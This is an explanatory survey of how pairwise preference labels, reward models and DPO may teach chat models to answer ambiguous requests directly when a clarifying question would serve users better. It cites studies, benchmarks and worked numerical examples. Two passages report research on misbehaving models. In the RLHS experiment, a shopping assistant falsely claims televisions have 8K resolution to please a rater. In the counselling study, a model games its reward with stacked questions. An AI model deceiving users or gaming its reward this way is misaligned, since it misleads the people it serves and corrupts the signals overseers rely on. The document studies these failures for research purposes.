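# Preference labels and ambiguous requests in chat training

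## How pairwise preference labels train a chat model

Preference training is the stage at which a chat model learns from comparisons between replies. A rater marks the better of two replies to the same message, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make replies like that one more likely. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) asked what a model learns from such comparisons about handling ambiguous requests. A request is ambiguous if different people could send it with different things in mind, so that no single answer serves them all. What the model learns depends largely on what the rater sees and how the algorithm uses the mark.

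A chat model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, divides post-training into three kinds. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference fine-tuning uses pairwise comparisons, and Lambert credits it mostly with improving style and capturing preferences that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Not every developer uses all three. For example, LLM-jp-4, a Japanese and English model from 2026, went through only the first two.

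### What the rater sees

The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a conversation, two candidate replies to its last message, and a mark for the better reply. Trainers call the better reply "chosen" and the other "rejected". Comparisons are popular because judging is easier than writing. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert gives the example of someone who could not compose a good poem about a goldfish but can still pick the better of two. Some projects also collect ratings of single replies, such as 4 out of 5, but according to the lecture almost everyone trains on pairs.

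At first the raters were people. To train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine replies to each prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the rater and the person asking were usually strangers. The contractors had to infer what the person intended, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues noted that contractors could misjudge the intention because they saw only the prompt.

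In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had the same person write the messages and rate the replies. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The worker knew what the message meant, but still had to choose a reply before the next message. Developers give raters written instructions of varying length, and Bai and colleagues mostly left the meaning of "helpful" to the workers' own intuition.

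Today the rater is often another language model, called an LLM judge. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple example. The developers sampled four replies to each prompt from their own model and had a second model, gpt-oss-120b, score them. For most prompts, it scored helpfulness from 1 to 10. The best and worst replies became the pair. The developers kept helpfulness pairs only if the best reply scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points, and they dropped any pair in which one reply was more than one and a half times as long as the other. This left about 155,000 pairs for the smaller of their two models and 144,000 for the larger.

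Human annotators and the judge both compare replies using only the conversation so far. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the standard practice, in which annotators get the conversation history and rank options for the assistant's next turn. A preference given this way, without seeing what follows the reply, can be called an "isolated label."

### From marks to scores

A pile of marks has to become something a training algorithm can use, and the usual tool is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every reply a score r and links the scores to the chance that a rater picks one reply over another:

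P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding 10 to both leaves the chance unchanged.

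The scores come from a reward model, which is normally a language model with a small extra layer. It reads the prompt and one reply and outputs a single number. Developers train it to make the observed preference labels probable, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs.

In an example from Lambert's lecture, an annotator compares two replies about the capital of France and prefers a longer one, which adds a date and the Eiffel Tower, to a bare "Paris." Suppose both replies start with a score of 0, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the longer one is 50%. The loss moves each score in proportion to how far that prediction fell short of 100%, which is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the longer reply rises to 0.5 and the bare one falls to −0.5. The gap is now 1 and the prediction is 73%. If a second rater agrees, each score moves by only 0.27, because the model already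 gave that choice a 73% chance. If the second rater disagrees, each score moves by 0.73 in the other direction, which puts the bare reply slightly ahead.

Over many labels these pushes balance out. If 70% of raters prefer the longer reply, the gap settles near 0.85, the logarithm of 70/30. The gap therefore measures how often raters choose one reply over the other, but not how much the choice matters to them. Bai and colleagues asked workers how strong each preference was, but they used the answers only to throw out the weakest comparisons and gave all the others equal weight. They also checked the formula against held-out data and found that, for a reward model trained on helpfulness labels alone, the predicted chances matched the real choices very well.

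Training a real reward model adjusts the network's weights instead of a table of scores, so a label on one pair also shifts the scores of similar replies to other prompts. The purpose of a reward model is to score replies that no rater has seen.

### From scores to behaviour

The older way to use the scores is reinforcement learning. The chat model, which in this setting is called the policy and written π, produces a reply to a prompt. The reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. The quantity to maximise is the average of

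r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the reply, and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is a charge for drifting away from that copy, and β sets the price. Without it the policy could wander off to odd replies that the reward model scores badly wrong, or collapse onto a few favourites. In InstructGPT each round of this training consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score, and then it was over.

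Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the maximisation problem above has an exact solution. For any reward function the best policy is π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt. Read backwards, the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

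r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, with y_w for the chosen reply and y_l for the rejected one:

L = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

A reply's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's current probability of writing it and its probability when training began. Minimising the loss raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's. Pairs that the model still scores in the wrong order get the most weight, and the weight shrinks once the model has them right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

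LLM-jp-4 used DPO with β = 0.5. With that value, if training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one, the gap is 0.69 and the implied chance that a rater prefers the chosen reply is two in three. Reinforcement learning and DPO differ considerably in compute and stability, but both can use the same pairs, and neither adds information beyond what the rater knew when choosing.

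### Ambiguous requests

Zhang and colleagues use the question "How many medals did the US win in the 2016 Olympics?" on a poster about their work because it has two correct answers. The answer is 121 if the asker means all medals and 46 if they mean only gold, and the wording doesn't show which they mean. Each possible meaning is a reading of the request.

Such questions are common. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to about 14,000 questions that people had typed into Google. If a question had several distinct and equally plausible answers, they counted it as ambiguous and had the workers rewrite it once for each answer, so that each rewrite had only that answer. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets were ambiguous. In a sample of 100, the most common cause was an unclear event, such as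 whether a question about two television characters' wedding meant the informal or the legal one. The next was unclear properties, such as whether a season's episode count includes a bonus episode. The medals question is of the second kind. Workers often noticed the ambiguity only after some reading. For example, the first Harry Potter film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, and few people who ask when it "came out" will have both dates in mind.

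A question can be hard without being ambiguous. Finding out how many of the 554 athletes the United States sent to Rio were under 21 on the opening day would take a while, but there is one answer and every asker wants it. A request also isn't ambiguous just because many replies would be good. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) puts such open requests in a separate class. For example, someone who asks for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career would be content with any of many different lists.

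Lack of knowledge is harder to tell apart from a misreading of the question, since either one gives the asker a wrong number. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a test that separates the two by giving models the intended reading along with the question. Gemini-2.5-Flash then did much better, but Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved only a little because it often did not know the answer under any reading. A clarifying question does little for the asker if the model cannot answer the clarified version.

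A model's knowledge also limits which ambiguities it can detect. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes "world ambiguity", the alternatives that the question allows, from "model ambiguity", the alternatives that a particular model can reach with its knowledge. A model that had learned the figure 121 but not the 46 might be unable to give a second answer.

A request is "underspecified" if it lacks a needed detail, such as "What's the weather like?" with no place given. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back when they should, defines underspecified and ambiguous requests separately. The line between them isn't sharp, since different askers would have different places in mind. In practice, though, anyone can see that the weather question lacks a place, and the natural response is a general request for more detail. Clarifying an ambiguous request by asking "all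 medals or just gold?" requires knowing that the two counts exist and differ.

### The possible replies

A model can respond to an ambiguous request in several ways. For the medals question they might look like this:

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Committed answer | The US won 121 medals. |
| Multi-reading answer | The US won 121 medals, 46 of them gold. |
| One clarifying question | Are you asking about all medals or just gold? |
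| A long list of questions | All medals or just gold? Does a relay count once or once per runner? Do you want the tally from the closing ceremony or the current one? |
| Refusal | I can't answer that without more information. |

A committed answer assumes one reading of the request without saying so. A few extra words can reveal that reading. For example, an asker who wanted the number of gold medals can see from "121 in total" that 121 is not that number. Some papers call an answer that covers several readings an Overton response, and others call it a hedge.

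Researchers have disagreed about whether a model should answer every reading of an ambiguous request or ask which one the user meant. Min and colleagues wanted every reading answered at once, so as not to prolong the user's search. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead proposed asking one question to identify the intended reading, and supplied 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question for each. Zhang and colleagues also train models to ask, but they allow that answering every reading may suit a request with only a few. The medals question suits that approach especially well, because it has only two readings and the answer to each is a number.

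Some real replies fit more than one row of the table. For example, a model can give the total and then ask whether the asker wanted only the golds. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) therefore records separately whether a reply contains an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. Papers also count replies differently. *AbstentionBench* counts a reply as an "abstention" if it acknowledges the ambiguity and then answers each reading, even though the asker gets both numbers.

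## Why a reply judged on its own can beat a useful question

If a user asks how many medals the US won in 2016 but wants only the gold count, it would help if the model asked "All medals or just gold?" before answering. A rater who compares that question with "The US won 121 medals" may still prefer the answer. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues conjectured that such labels teach chat models to answer when they should ask, because the rater judges a reply without seeing what it leads to and isn't the person who sent the request. Zhang and colleagues made the same conjecture later that year.

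### The argument

The first of the argument's four premises is that a clarifying question helps the asker only in a later turn. Someone who asks how many medals the US won and gets a question back doesn't learn the number until they have replied "just gold" and the model has answered "46". An answer that commits to one interpretation helps immediately, if it helps at all.

The second premise is that a rater who labels replies in isolation doesn't see that later exchange. The rater sees only the request and two replies, one with a number and one without. Herlihy and colleagues suggest that such raters may find an attempt at an answer more helpful than a question, even if the attempt is wrong or too long. Raters also rarely learn that a question turned out well, because finding out takes several turns.

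The third premise is that a rater must decide what the request meant in order to judge whether "121" is a good answer, and may do so without noticing that there was a choice. A rater who takes "medals" to mean all medals sees 121 as the right answer rather than a guess, and a clarifying question as a delay. Raters can differ from askers in taste as well as in interpretation. Herlihy and colleagues cite evidence that raters like longer replies than end users do, which would push a model towards answers that cover several interpretations.

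The last premise is that training follows the labels. If raters regularly prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question, the chat model learns to answer. InstructGPT's training scored one reply at a time, so a question's score could not reflect the later answer it made possible.

### Two objectives

Herlihy and colleagues formalize the argument by modeling a conversation as a partially observed decision process, in which an agent makes a series of choices without seeing everything that determines how well they turn out. Here the hidden part is the asker's goal, θ. The asker sends a query q, which may leave out some of the goal. The model replies with a, the asker responds with o, and this continues until the asker stops. A function U gives the value of the conversation to an asker with that goal.

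The best policy π* is the one with the highest average value over the people who use the chatbot:

π* = argmax_π E_{(θ,q) ~ askers} E_{a ~ π} [ U(θ, q, [a, o]*, a) ]

E stands for an average, and [a, o]* for any number of exchanges between the query and the final reply. Preference training, according to Herlihy and colleagues, aims at something else:

π_RLHF = argmax_π E_{(θ,q) ~ raters} E_{a ~ π} [ U(θ, q, a) ]

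Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores a single reply rather than a whole conversation. Raters judge that reply against the goals they suppose the asker had. Scoring the whole conversation would give a clarifying question credit for the better reply that follows it. When the question is scored on its own, it gets no credit because the asker never responds.

The second formula simplifies real practice a little, since raters often see earlier turns of the conversation as well as the query.

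### The medals question in numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two differences combine. Suppose that 60% of askers mean all medals and 40% mean only gold. A right answer is worth 1 to the asker and a wrong one 0. If the model asks a clarifying question first, its final answer is right 95% of the time, but the extra turn subtracts 0.1 from the value to the asker.

The committed answer "121" is right for 60% of askers, so it is worth 0.60 on average. Asking is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. More generally, if the model knows the answer to every reading, asking wins when

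(chance of a right answer after asking) − (cost of asking) > (share of askers with the commonest reading)

With these numbers, asking is better as long as fewer than 85% of askers intend the most common reading. If 90% meant all medals, the model should just answer 121. Raising the penalty for asking to 0.4 would also change the result, because asking would then be worth only 0.55, less than the committed answer is worth even with the 60/40 split.

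*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of the same form to test how well models clarify. A conversation gets 1 point if the model identifies what the simulated asker wants. It then loses points for every token the model writes and for unhelpful behaviour, such as asking again after the meaning is clear. The benchmark gives each reading the same probability and excludes requests where one reading clearly dominates, so it concentrates on cases where a question is likely to be worthwhile.

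The rater's scores can differ from these values because the rater may judge the reply on its own, may assume the common reading of the request instead of considering everyone who could have sent it, or may do both. The table gives the scores for each combination.

| | Rater judges the reply alone | Rater sees how the conversation ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater assumes the common reading** | Answer 1, question −0.1 | Answer 1, question 0.85 |
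| **Scores reflect the askers' mix of readings** | Answer 0.60, question −0.1 | Answer 0.60, question 0.85 |

If a developer fixes only the horizon, so that raters see how the conversation ends, the question's score rises from −0.1 to 0.85. But a rater who assumes "all medals" still scores the immediate answer higher, at 1, because the question only leads to the same 121 a turn later. If the developer fixes only the reading, the immediate answer's score drops to 0.60, but the question stays at −0.1 because raters don't see how the conversation ends. The question scores higher than the immediate answer only if the developer fixes both.

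InstructGPT's contractors judged strangers' requests, so they belong in the top left cell. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages, so they fit better in the bottom left. A crowdworker who wanted the gold count would score even the wrong answer, "121", at 0, slightly above the question's −0.1.

The top row would be different for a rater who assumes "gold". After seeing how the conversation ends, that rater would give "121" a score of 0 and the question 0.85. If raters' readings split 60/40 like the askers', most raters would prefer the answer even though the question has the higher average score, so which reply training favors depends on whether it counts votes or averages scores.

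The calculation also leaves out an answer that covers several readings, which would do well in every cell of the table. Such an answer gets harder to write as the number of readings grows. *Knowing but Not Showing* used a sample of AmbigQA questions in which the 575 ambiguous ones averaged about 4.3 readings. A request for a film recommendation could have far more.

### Objections to the premises

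Askers can also correct a committed answer in a later turn. For example, someone who wanted the gold count and got 121 can write "I meant gold" and receive 46. Suppose everyone who gets the wrong count does this, with the same penalty and the same 95% success rate as for a clarifying question. Committing is then worth 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.94, more than the 0.85 for asking, because most askers get their answer immediately and only the others need another turn.

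This objection depends on people noticing the mistake. If half of the misread askers notice and the rest leave with the wrong number, committing is worth 0.77 and asking is better again. The two break even when about 74% notice, and people are more likely to notice if the reply makes its interpretation clear, as "121 in total" does.

Real users do correct chatbots. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found that the odds of users clarifying after a misunderstanding were about 2.8 times as high with Gemini as with ChatGPT in conversations about finance, and 2.5 times as high in conversations about health. The users had chosen their own chatbots, so the gap may partly reflect who uses which. Counts like these also leave out people who never noticed that the model had misread them, and the objection depends on how many such people there are. Isolated labels don't help here either, because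 they are collected before anyone can see whether the asker easily fixes a wrong guess or is harmed by it.

A model can also ask a clarifying question and still answer wrongly. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained models on PACIFIC, a benchmark of multi-turn question answering. The models quickly got better at deciding when to ask, but their final answers remained much less accurate, even when they had made the right decision. If the success rate after a question were 70% instead of 95%, asking would be worth 0.60, the same as committing. That comparison favors committing, though, because it assumes that the model always gets the total right. If the model also got the total wrong 30% of the time, committing would be worth only 0.42.

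Raters could also imagine the next turn without seeing it, since most people understand what a clarifying question is for. If the scores reflect the askers' mix of readings, a rater who credits the question with three-quarters of its later benefit will rate it about as highly as the answer. But imagining the next turn doesn't help a rater who assumes the common reading. That rater pictures the model asking "All medals or just gold?", replies "all medals", and gets the 121 that the other reply already contains.

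It is also unclear how much raters imagine the rest of the conversation. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators tended to skip the later part of the replies they compared. Someone who doesn't finish both replies probably isn't working out how the conversation would continue. Raters might not even read a question at the end of a long reply.

Raters' predictions can also be systematically wrong. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a reply can influence the rater's expectations, so training rewards replies that make the rater expect a good outcome. They trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer, played by a larger Llama model, could not. In one version, the simulated customer compared two conversations right after choosing a product. In the other, it first found out whether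 the product met its needs.

When the customer rated immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell, eventually below zero. In one example, the assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had 8K resolution, when none did. When the customer rated after learning the outcome, satisfaction and real value rose together. The experiment was about false claims rather than ambiguous requests, so it supports the argument only by analogy. A confident "121" might similarly give a rater the impression that the asker will be satisfied.

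Developers can also tell raters to reward questions. Ouyang and colleagues did so in the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation, which list asking for clarification as helpful if an instruction is too confusing. But such a rule works only if the rater recognises that a request is ambiguous, and the medals question looks perfectly clear to anyone who has thought of only one reading. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) similarly points out that a request that is ambiguous to one user may be clear to another.

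Other rules may discourage clarifying questions. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human preference labels, tell annotators to penalise answers that are too short and lack important information, although length by itself should usually not affect the ranking. A clarifying question is short and doesn't contain the information the asker wanted, so an annotator could easily penalise it. But telling raters to favour every question would make the model ask even when 95% of askers mean the same thing.

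The last premise, that training follows the labels, also has a gap, because it requires labels on ambiguous requests. InstructGPT's contractors skipped tasks that were very unclear, and Herlihy and colleagues suspect that clear, simple requests are overrepresented in preference data generally. A model might therefore rarely ask questions because it has seen few comparisons involving them, rather than because raters marked them down. In that case, adding more ambiguous requests to the data might help, but if raters judged them in the usual way, the new labels could still favour answers over questions.

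### What GPT-4 did with underspecified requests

The argument matters only if people often send requests that leave something important out. Herlihy and colleagues randomly sampled 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and had GPT-4 sort them. It labelled a query "critically" underspecified if a good answer would be difficult without some missing fact. This group contained 142 of the 600 queries, or just under 24%. In one, the sender wanted places to park near 72nd Street, and in another, the sender said that a friend barely talks to them anymore. The group also includes requests that aren't ambiguous, such as one for promising science channels on YouTube, which many different lists could satisfy.

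The 24% is only a rough estimate. When the researchers tested the classifier on artificial queries, it found 14% of the critically underspecified ones, and 58% of the queries it put in that category belonged there. The test mechanically counted a request for a film, gift or plant as critically underspecified if it stated at most one of the asker's four requirements. GPT-4 may reasonably have thought some of these gave enough detail to answer. Still, the true share on OpenAssistant could be considerably higher or lower.

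The researchers also found that GPT-4 itself, with its default settings, answered directly far more often than it did anything else, on both real and artificial queries and at every level of underspecification. As queries became less complete, it asked more questions and gave more answers that covered several readings.

Later models behaved similarly on factual questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 along with Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 models, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. Typically more than 95% of their replies contained an answer. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Most of the models could often identify an ambiguous question when prompted to judge it, with success rates of 60–80% in many cases. But they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous,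 so some of this success came from overusing the label. GPT-4, however, recognised only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions, so its direct answers may come partly from failing to notice ambiguity, as well as from any learned reluctance to ask.

In more recent tests of models working as agents on longer tasks, how often the models ask questions varies widely. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *AM-Bench* (2026) ran agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information, using several harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agents asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of runs on most harnesses, but in 26.6% on one called NullClaw. The rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so how often a model asks depends on its harness as well as its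 training.

### A repair by prompting

Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether asking questions would have led to better results. They invented users who wanted a film and had up to four requirements, covering genre, release date, audience and running time. Each user's first message revealed only some of these. If GPT-4 recommended films, the conversation ended, and the score was the share of requirements the films met. If it asked questions, a simulated user revealed only the requirements it was asked about, and GPT-4 then had another turn.

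Replies with up to three questions scored nothing at first, but after the second turn they scored higher than direct answers, especially when the original request was critically underspecified. Answers that covered several readings of the request scored lower than direct ones because they included films that didn't match the user's tastes. The clarifying questions were also the shortest replies on average. GPT-4's direct answers to the vaguest requests were the longest because it added explanations and extra recommendations.

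The researchers then tried to get GPT-4 to ask at the right times without retraining it. Prompting it to consider whether it had enough information before replying changed little. They also tried a prompt called ClarifyFlex, with instructions to ask about the most relevant missing factors if important ones were missing, and otherwise to answer directly. With this prompt, GPT-4 asked about critically underspecified requests, asked fewer questions as requests became more complete, and answered complete requests directly. Using ClarifyFlex for the first reply and the default settings for the next gave the best recommendations for the vaguest requests, though the advantage shrank as requests became more complete. But on the vaguest requests GPT-4 tended to ask more than three questions, which the researchers had classed as interrogation and described as irrational for a user to put up with.

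Their other method learns from past conversations which type of reply to use. It estimates Q(C, τ), the final value of a conversation if the model follows the conversation so far, C, with a reply of type τ and then continues as usual. For each new request, the system found the five most similar earlier requests, averaged how well each type of reply had worked for them, and gave GPT-4 the prompt for the best type. This beat the default at every level of underspecification and did slightly better than ClarifyFlex.

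With real conversation logs, this method could correct both the horizon and the reading of the request, since the ratings would cover whole conversations and come from the askers. But a log records only the reply that the chatbot gave, while the researchers in the experiment could simulate every type of reply to every request.

The simulated users were also more cooperative than real people. They always answered truthfully and never left the conversation, and the recommendation score didn't penalize the extra turn. But the simulation was biased against questions in one way, because the users couldn't give any details beyond their listed requirements. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call for tests with people.

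In the experiments, GPT-4 could ask useful questions but usually didn't unless prompted to. The experiments don't show that labeling replies in isolation caused this, because they only compare the same finished model under different prompts and don't include a version from before preference training.

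## Evidence that preference training discourages clarifying questions

Researchers can test whether preference training discourages clarifying questions by comparing the same model before and after that training. To test whether isolated labels are the reason, they would also have to train models on labels collected in different ways. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) made the before-and-after comparison with small open models.

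### Before and after preference training

Shaikh and colleagues studied "grounding acts", the things people say to check or show that they understand each other. A clarification checks what the other person meant, as in "Are you referring to...?" A follow-up question treats the meaning as clear and asks for more information. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals to donate to charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was about to speak, the researchers gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then sorted both the model's message and the person's real one by grounding act. Human supporters clarified in 3.05% of their messages and human teachers in 3.77%. GPT-3.5 never clarified as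 a supporter and did so in 0.57% of its messages as a teacher.

To find out which stage of training produced that gap, the researchers trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, themselves. They fine-tuned it on example conversations from the UltraChat dataset, then ran DPO on preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and had each version write its own replies in the emotional-support conversations.

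Their main measure was agreement with the human supporters, which they calculated as Cohen's κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of turns on which the model and the person made the same choice about whether to clarify, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each clarifies. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. A model that clarified at every turn would do so whenever the person did, but it would still score 0.

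Agreement, measured by κ, fell as DPO continued. The correlation between training steps and κ was −0.78 for clarifications, −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements. Instruction fine-tuning showed no such trend.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama 7B models from the Archangel collection, which other researchers had trained on human feedback. The feedback included OpenAssistant data and the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected from crowdworkers. Training used DPO for one model and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for another. The table gives the results for clarifications in the emotional-support conversations.

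| | Messages that clarify | Agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after instruction fine-tuning | 0.47% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B after DPO | 0.93% | 0.10 |
| Llama 7B before fine-tuning | 3.01% | 0.14 |
| Llama 7B after instruction fine-tuning | 2.24% | 0.14 |
| Llama 7B after DPO | 2.11% | 0.05 |
| Llama 7B after PPO | 2.58% | 0.07 |
| Human supporters | 3.05% | 0.48 |

The human κ comes from a separate test in which two counsellors independently continued each of 50 conversations. It rests on only four clarifications.

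Preference training didn't clearly make these models clarify less often. Mistral clarified about twice as often after DPO, and Llama slightly more often after PPO. But the counts are tiny. The conversations, cut to 22 messages each, contain about 1,100 supporter messages, so Mistral's rates correspond to roughly five clarifications before DPO and ten after. The largest drop, from 3.01% to 2.24%, came when Llama was trained to imitate example replies, before any preference training.

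Llama's agreement with people fell by more than half with either algorithm, which suggests that the models got worse at choosing when to clarify. The evidence from Mistral is weaker. Mistral's κ before and after DPO differed by much less than the margin of error, so the finding depends on the trend across ten versions from a single training run. The researchers also started DPO from the version with the highest agreement. That version's score was probably due in part to luck, so agreement might have fallen regardless of what the labels rewarded.

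Follow-up questions, however, became rarer in every comparison. Mistral asked them in 20.0% of its messages before DPO and 16.0% after. Llama's rate fell from 15.2% to 11.2% with DPO and to 12.1% with PPO. When someone says that their friends are upset about their new job, a supporter might ask whether the person is happy about it. Such a question doesn't resolve an ambiguity, but its benefit also comes in a later turn, so the decline fits the argument about isolated labels.

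### Questions in the preference data

Shaikh and colleagues looked for a possible cause in UltraFeedback. They found a question in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. If questions occur independently in the two replies of a pair, a reply with a question is preferred to one without about 42% of the time. This corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score 0.34 lower, which is a mild penalty. The real penalty may be larger. If some prompts tend to produce questions in both replies, fewer pairs have a question in only one, so the same overall difference implies a stronger preference within those pairs.

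The count includes any reply that contains a question, so an offer like "Would you like more examples?" counts the same as a clarifying question like "All medals or just gold?" Replies with questions may also have been worse in other ways. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, so they can't show what human raters prefer.

The researchers suggest that people who judge a single step may agree on qualities such as accuracy and relevance, and so favour replies that deal with the prompt immediately. Herlihy and colleagues make a similar conjecture. A simple test would be to reverse or balance the labels on pairs that involve questions and train the model again, but the researchers didn't do this.

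### When raters prefer questions

Isolated labels don't always count against questions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5 for counselling, using a reward model that predicted which next reply to a patient a clinical psychologist would prefer.

The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the model's score on MindEval, a benchmark that rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.4. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward without getting better at the task.

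Baldo and colleagues used another language model to identify bad habits that the reward model was encouraging. Every five training steps, it examined high-scoring replies, and the run then penalised each habit it found. It found 20 habits, including asking two or more distinct questions in a single turn and offering the patient a choice of directions for the conversation. By the end of training without penalties, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits.

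Stacked questions appeared again when the model held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. They also appeared after the researchers retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the listed habits.

The conversations with a simulated patient did not fully solve the problem of isolated labels, because the reward model still scored each reply using only the conversation up to that point. The model's reward was the average of those scores, so an early question could gain a little if later replies scored well, but no score depended on whether the patient was better off at the end.

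In counselling, a question can be part of the help, because it shows interest and gets the patient to talk. A psychologist who sees only that reply can therefore rate it highly. "All medals or just gold?" doesn't help someone who asked for a medal count in the same way. Whether labels on single replies favour answers over questions thus seems to depend on the raters and the task. In the counselling case, the labels apparently led to too many questions.

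The result is only indirect evidence about clarifying questions, because a counsellor's stacked questions may not be about what the patient meant. Baldo and colleagues also inferred from patterns in high-scoring replies that the reward model gave stacked questions higher scores. Adding a question to an otherwise identical reply and measuring the change in score would be a more direct test.

### How often current models ask

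The ten models in *Knowing but Not Showing* clarified in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions, although most could often recognise the ambiguity when told to look for it. Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie, who ran the tests, think that training has rewarded models for answers that raters find useful and so taught them not to express uncertainty. They tested only finished models, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

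Su and Cardie also found that models asked even fewer clarifying questions when the prompt included Wikipedia passages about the user's question. A passage containing one answer may make the question look settled, even if it has a different answer under another interpretation. Since the models were the same with and without the passages, their low rate of asking depends partly on the prompt.

The newest models in those tests were from the GPT-4.1 generation, but models from 2026 behave similarly. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". Some versions left only the task unclear, and others also lacked details.

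| | Asked when the task was unclear | Asked when details were also missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with a prompt to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% |

The researchers counted each first reply as either a question or an answer, so the figures may not show replies that did both. On the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 asked a clarifying question 5.1% of the time, close to the highest rate among the older models.

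Zhang, Bao and colleagues take the effect of the prompt as evidence that Qwen could already ask clarifying questions and that post-training had suppressed this ability. But the same prompt made Qwen ask questions in response to 42.8% of the complete requests, which needed no clarification. The prompt made Qwen ask more often but hardly improved its ability to tell when a question was needed. Shaikh and colleagues got a similar result when they told GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up where necessary. It then asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for human supporters, and its agreement with people about when to clarify was slightly worse than chance.

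Prompting worked better for models that search the web. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), prompting ten models to look for ambiguity and ask about it raised their average F1 score for detecting ambiguity from 45.3% to 64.9%. The F1 score penalises both misses and false alarms. The share of tasks with a correct final answer rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

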